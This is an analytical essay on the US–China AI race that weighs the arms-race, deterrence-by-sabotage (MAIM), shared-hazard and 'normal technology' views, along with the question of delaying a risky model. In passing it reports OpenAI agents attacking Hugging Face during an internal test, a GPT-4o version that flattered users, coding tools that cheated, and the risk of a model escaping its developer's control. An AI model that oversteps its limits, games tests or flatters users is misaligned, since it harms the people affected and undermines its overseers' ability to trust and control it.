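James Lewis of CEPA, a Washington think tank, objects that nobody knows what to count in AI, whereas governments in the naval race before the First World War could count one another's battleships. He sees AI as a software tool that dozens of private companies develop for profit, so he would judge success by revenue and market share. His claim that AI is "not easily made lethal" looks weaker now that OpenAI has rated one of its own models Critical for cyberattack.

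Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, also denies that there is an arms race, but warns that competitors who believe in one may cut corners on testing. The mistaken belief could then cause some of the harm people fear from a real race.

Writers who accept the arms-race frame disagree about what to do. In *Want AI Regulation?*, Laiq compares the present to a nuclear build-up run by private laboratories and wants a deal between the United States and China. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) think international rules would hold back the United States more than China, because they expect China to ignore the rules it dislikes.

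In 2018, the investor Kai-Fu Lee described a different race, in which he expected "winner-take-all economics" to concentrate wealth in a few American and Chinese companies. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) quotes the passage. Social networks tend towards monopoly because people join the one their friends use. This effect is weaker for chatbots, because a chatbot works about as well for someone whose friends all use a different one.

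### A game without an end

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, calls AI an "infinite game" with no clock, according to an unofficial transcript, *Jensen explaining how to win the AI race*. The phrase comes from the religious scholar James Carse, who distinguished games played to win from games played to keep playing. In December 2025 Huang said on a podcast that no single breakthrough would decide the race and that it wouldn't have a clear winner, according to CoinDesk's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Tells Joe Rogan AI Race Is Real* (2025).

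Huang hasn't stuck to this view. A month earlier he had told the *Financial Times* that China "is going to win the AI race". He then said in a statement that China was "nanoseconds behind" and that America had to win, according to TRT World's *Nvidia CEO says China will 'win the AI race'*.

Huang's advice has been steadier. According to Business Today's *US chip restrictions could strengthen Huawei*, he wants the world to build its AI on American technology and thinks export limits help Huawei. Nvidia also needs this to sell more chips, though he accepts that national security should rule out some sales.

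The Stimson Center, another Washington think tank, published a version with less money at stake. Scott argues in *Beyond the Space Race* that each advance in AI builds on the last, so AGI may arrive too gradually for anyone to say exactly when it did. He wants more countries to take part in building AI, partly because a system trained on data from Californians may work badly in Cameroon.

Scott's examples of shared technology are the internet and GPS. GPS is an awkward choice, since the American military built and still runs it. China, Russia and the European Union built their own satellite navigation systems so they wouldn't have to depend on it. People everywhere benefited from the technology, but their governments still cared who controlled it.

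### The case against racing

Arbel and Tokson, two American law professors, argue more fully in *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026) that the race is a mistake. They first argue that it has no finish line, because weapons have always spread to other countries able to build them, and software spreads faster. Like Gwern, they think a country could win for good only by crippling or subduing its rival. They think politicians who mean this by "winning" should say so and let the public debate it.

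They also argue that a leader who speeds up pulls its rivals along:

- Google published the design behind today's language models in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google.
- OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 and kept its methods secret. But everyone could now see that the approach worked, and DeepSeek released R1 four months later.
- Anthropic says three Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models for distillation.

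Some technological leads do last. Arbel and Tokson cite stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips, which depend on factories, enormous investment and know-how that is hard to write down. They accept that, by the same reasoning, America's lead in chips should outlast its lead in models, and suggest that a government that wants a durable lead should invest in chips, data centres and power stations.

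They doubt that self-improving AI would change the situation, because they think research usually brings diminishing returns and that chips and electricity would become the bottleneck. They exaggerate China's advantage in electricity by writing that it added more generating capacity in 2024 than the entire American grid has. China added about 430 gigawatts, roughly a third of the American total.

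If the prize is small, the harm from racing matters more. Arbel and Tokson think a race gives developers a reason, or an excuse, to neglect safety, and pushes armies to let machines make decisions that people should make. They quote the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, saying that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Each country's rush also looks threatening to the other, so belief in a race may help create one. Arbel and Tokson would keep trying to lead in AI, but would judge safety rules by costs and benefits, as governments do for medicines and cars. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* likewise argues that national security requires stronger regulation of AI.

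#### The reply from self-improvement

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer critics who thought a lead of a few months couldn't be decisive. They argue that a country that fully automated its AI research might reach superintelligence before anyone else could catch up. They quote Sam Altman's suggestion that AI might one day do a decade of research in a month. At that rate, a rival four months behind would lack 40 years of research.

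Arbel and Tokson say that followers would catch up soon after they began automating their own research. But even a follower who always stays four months behind could face an unbearable disadvantage if enough happens in four months. Knowledge might also leak less if the leader kept its automated researchers to itself.

Nobody has shown that research can accelerate this much, so the reply establishes only that it might. Arbel and Tokson take the possibility seriously. They concede that the strategic advantages of superintelligence could be enormous, but think that building it before anyone knows how to make it safe would be suicidal. Their case now depends on nobody being able to gain those advantages safely, rather than on the advantages being small, which brings it much closer to the idea of a shared hazard.

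Critics of the race talk hope that developers would take more care without it, but this is also uncertain because the leading American companies would still compete for one another's customers.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, accepts that a superintelligent AI could give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, but concludes that rivals wouldn't wait for that to happen. According to *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a summary of the paper, a state would have reason to attack another state's project whether it expected the project to succeed or to get out of control.

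They called this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction (MAD) of the Cold War. Hendrycks and Khoja describe how governments could make it more stable:

1. They spy on one another's AI projects and say which activities they won't tolerate, above all fully automated AI research.
2. If a rival goes ahead, they respond with increasingly serious sabotage.
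3. They avoid protecting their own data centres so heavily that a rival takes this as preparation for a bid to dominate.
4. Over time, they add inspections and agreements, which states will take seriously because sabotage is the alternative.

Sabotage is feasible for now because the largest data centres are too big and too hot to hide easily underground, and most AI companies have poor security. A government would still have to decide which projects to watch. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 count of 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, though very few of them could afford a frontier training run today.

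Critics say the threat of sabotage might not deter anyone, because a state loses much the same thing whether it gives up its project or has it sabotaged. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage could still slow a determined state and make it spend money on protection. Another critic, David Abecassis, warns that AI might go from automated research to superintelligence in days or weeks, before rivals could react. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that under most projections this would take months to years, but there is no precedent to test those projections against.

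#### Why the Lowy author thinks deterrence fails

Lowy Institute's *The Nuclear Fallacy* (2026) rejects the Cold War comparison. Nuclear deterrence worked because the victim of an attack could still retaliate, so neither side gained by attacking first. The paper argues that AGI would leave the loser no way to retaliate. If the AI went wrong, holding back would not have protected the loser either.

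The article shares its idea of a "suicide region" with *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, whose equations show where the comparison fails. Suppose, using invented numbers, that AGI has a 50% chance of working and is worth 100 to whoever launches it. Launching costs 10, and everyone loses 200 in a disaster.

| Choice | Expected payoff | If a disaster costs 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Launch AGI first | −60 | −160 |
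| Let the rival launch it | −100 | −200 |

Launching is better by 40 in both columns. Since the possible disaster is the same whoever launches, a worse disaster doesn't deter anyone. But in a nuclear standoff, holding back preserves the peace and is worth about 0, so a 50% chance of catastrophe makes attacking look terrible.

The model also includes a "saviour premium". A developer that thinks its AI is safer than its rival's has an extra reason to launch first. That reason grows with the size of the possible disaster, so fear of catastrophe can make a conscientious developer hurry.

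One remedy is for the winner to share the prize. If the loser received 40% in this example, both choices would be worth −80, so neither side would gain by going first. But the loser would need to trust a winner who no longer had any reason to keep the promise to share.

The comparison with nuclear weapons isn't quite fair, because the model assumes that an AGI rival will launch but a nuclear rival won't attack. If both sides waited to launch AGI, neither would face the disaster. The model describes a race that nobody expects to stop, so it can't show that stopping is impossible. It also implies that smaller disasters won't slow the race, yet OpenAI paused some training after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

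Hendrycks and Khoja's answer to earlier critics also applies to the Lowy Institute article. MAIM relies on stopping a project before it produces superintelligence, so it doesn't need a victim who can retaliate afterward. Deterrence could then work even if the first AGI would be unbeatable, but only if rivals noticed the project in time and could disable it. The Lowy article's objection is a good one against a strategy of waiting to retaliate, but it is much weaker when rivals plan to act early.

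### What specialists think is dangerous

In the 2025 collection by Kreps and colleagues, commissioned by RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, the political scientist James Fearon doubts the premise, shared by many of these arguments, that AGI could free a country from the threat of nuclear retaliation. An attacker would have to find every submarine and mobile launcher at the same moment, in an operation nobody could test beforehand. Even with perfect missile defence, an enemy could smuggle a bomb in, as traffickers smuggle drugs.

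North Korea illustrates his point, since a tiny economy with nuclear weapons can deter far richer countries from invading. If Fearon is right, a country that came second to AGI would be harmed but would survive. He worries more that AGI will help small groups make biological weapons. But leaders might not believe that they could safely come second, and Karl Mueller points out in the same collection that a mistaken fear could be enough to provoke an attack. Mueller also suggests that China might prefer to let America reach AGI first and then copy it, in which case China would have little reason to attack.

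Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree about when the danger is greatest. Kreps expects full AGI in 15 to 30 years and fears the period before it, when governments can't tell how far their rivals have got. She compares this to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through repeated crises partly because they misread each other. She thinks a faster race could be safer if developers disclosed enough for rivals to follow their progress. AGI might then help leaders foresee how an opponent would react to a blockade or sanctions.

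Brundage, who used to work at OpenAI, thinks racing itself is the danger. He predicted that by the end of 2027, AI would do almost every valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. He worries about a "flash war", in which automated weapons on both sides respond to each other faster than people can intervene.

He thinks competition has already made companies test less carefully. His evidence includes a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had to withdraw because it flattered users too much, and coding tools that cheated, but a few examples can't establish a trend.

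The two disagree partly because they expect AGI at such different times. Hurrying through a murky period makes more sense if it would otherwise last decades than if it will end in two years anyway. Kreps's plan also requires openness, which rivals in a race have reason to avoid. Brundage would start with common safety standards and ways to check that countries follow them. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe suggest an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military AI visibly different from civilian AI, for example by running the two on separate hardware.

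### AI as a normal technology

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. A technology can be "normal" in their sense and still be important. Like Jeffrey Ding, they expect AI to change a great deal, but over decades, as people learn to use it. They expect the change to take longest in hospitals and other places where mistakes can do serious harm.

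"AI as Normal Technology" argues that people can control AI with familiar tools, such as audits, monitoring and limits on what a system may do. It favors making society resilient to failures and attacks over trying to keep powerful AI in a few hands, which could create a single point of failure.

They also predicted that AI wouldn't do much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. In persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI raised more for charity than professional canvassers did. This is only slight evidence against the prediction, because giving away a few more pence is a very mild sacrifice.

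The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is a harder case for them, because hacking needs hardly any adoption. Slow adoption limits AI's benefits more reliably than its harms.

### A rival four months behind

Suppose the US government learns that a new American model is risky, and that the best Chinese developer is four months behind. The government can restrain all American companies at once, so it doesn't have to worry about OpenAI overtaking Anthropic during a delay.

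| Frame | Should the government delay the model? | The answer depends on whether |
|---|---|---|
| Arms race | Briefly, if at all | A four-month lead gives a usable military advantage |
| Winner-take-all market | No | Customers who leave during the delay stay away |
| Long competition over adoption | Yes | Users care more about reliability than about having the newest model |
| No race worth running | Yes, if the likely harm exceeds the cost | Rivals would soon match the model anyway |
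| Security dilemma | Yes, if the model could automate AI research and the rival accepts the same limit | Each side could detect and stop the other's project in time |
| Shared hazard | Yes, though fear of the rival may prevent it | The rival would launch an equally dangerous model regardless |
| Normal technology | It should usually restrict risky uses instead | The model can do serious harm before people widely adopt it |

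The length of the delay matters as much as the frame. The law professor Mirit Eyal-Cohen describes policymakers as caught between regulating AI and losing ground. With an estimated lead of four months, America could delay for three and still be a month ahead, even if China didn't slow down. Someone who thinks being first decides everything could therefore accept that delay, if the estimate was reliable.

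Even in the suicide-region model, a leader gains by using such a delay. The model assumes that safety improves with research time, but at a diminishing rate. If a year of research gives AGI a 50% chance of working safely, three more months raise this to 58%, and the leader can still launch first. A six-month delay is much harder to agree on, because it could put China two months ahead.

The government would also have to decide what to delay. If it feared that criminals would use the model for hacking, it could delay the public release while software companies fixed the flaws the model had found. The companies might have only four months. In April 2026, Huang said China already had enough computing power to train a model like Anthropic's Mythos, according to TechRadar's *'They have ghost cities, they have ghost data centers too'*.

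Delaying only the release would suit people who worry about losing the lead, since the company could keep using the model for research while its rivals could not distil it. But a delay would do little to stop a model from escaping its developer's control. The attack on Hugging Face began in an internal test, so the government would have had to restrict testing to prevent it.
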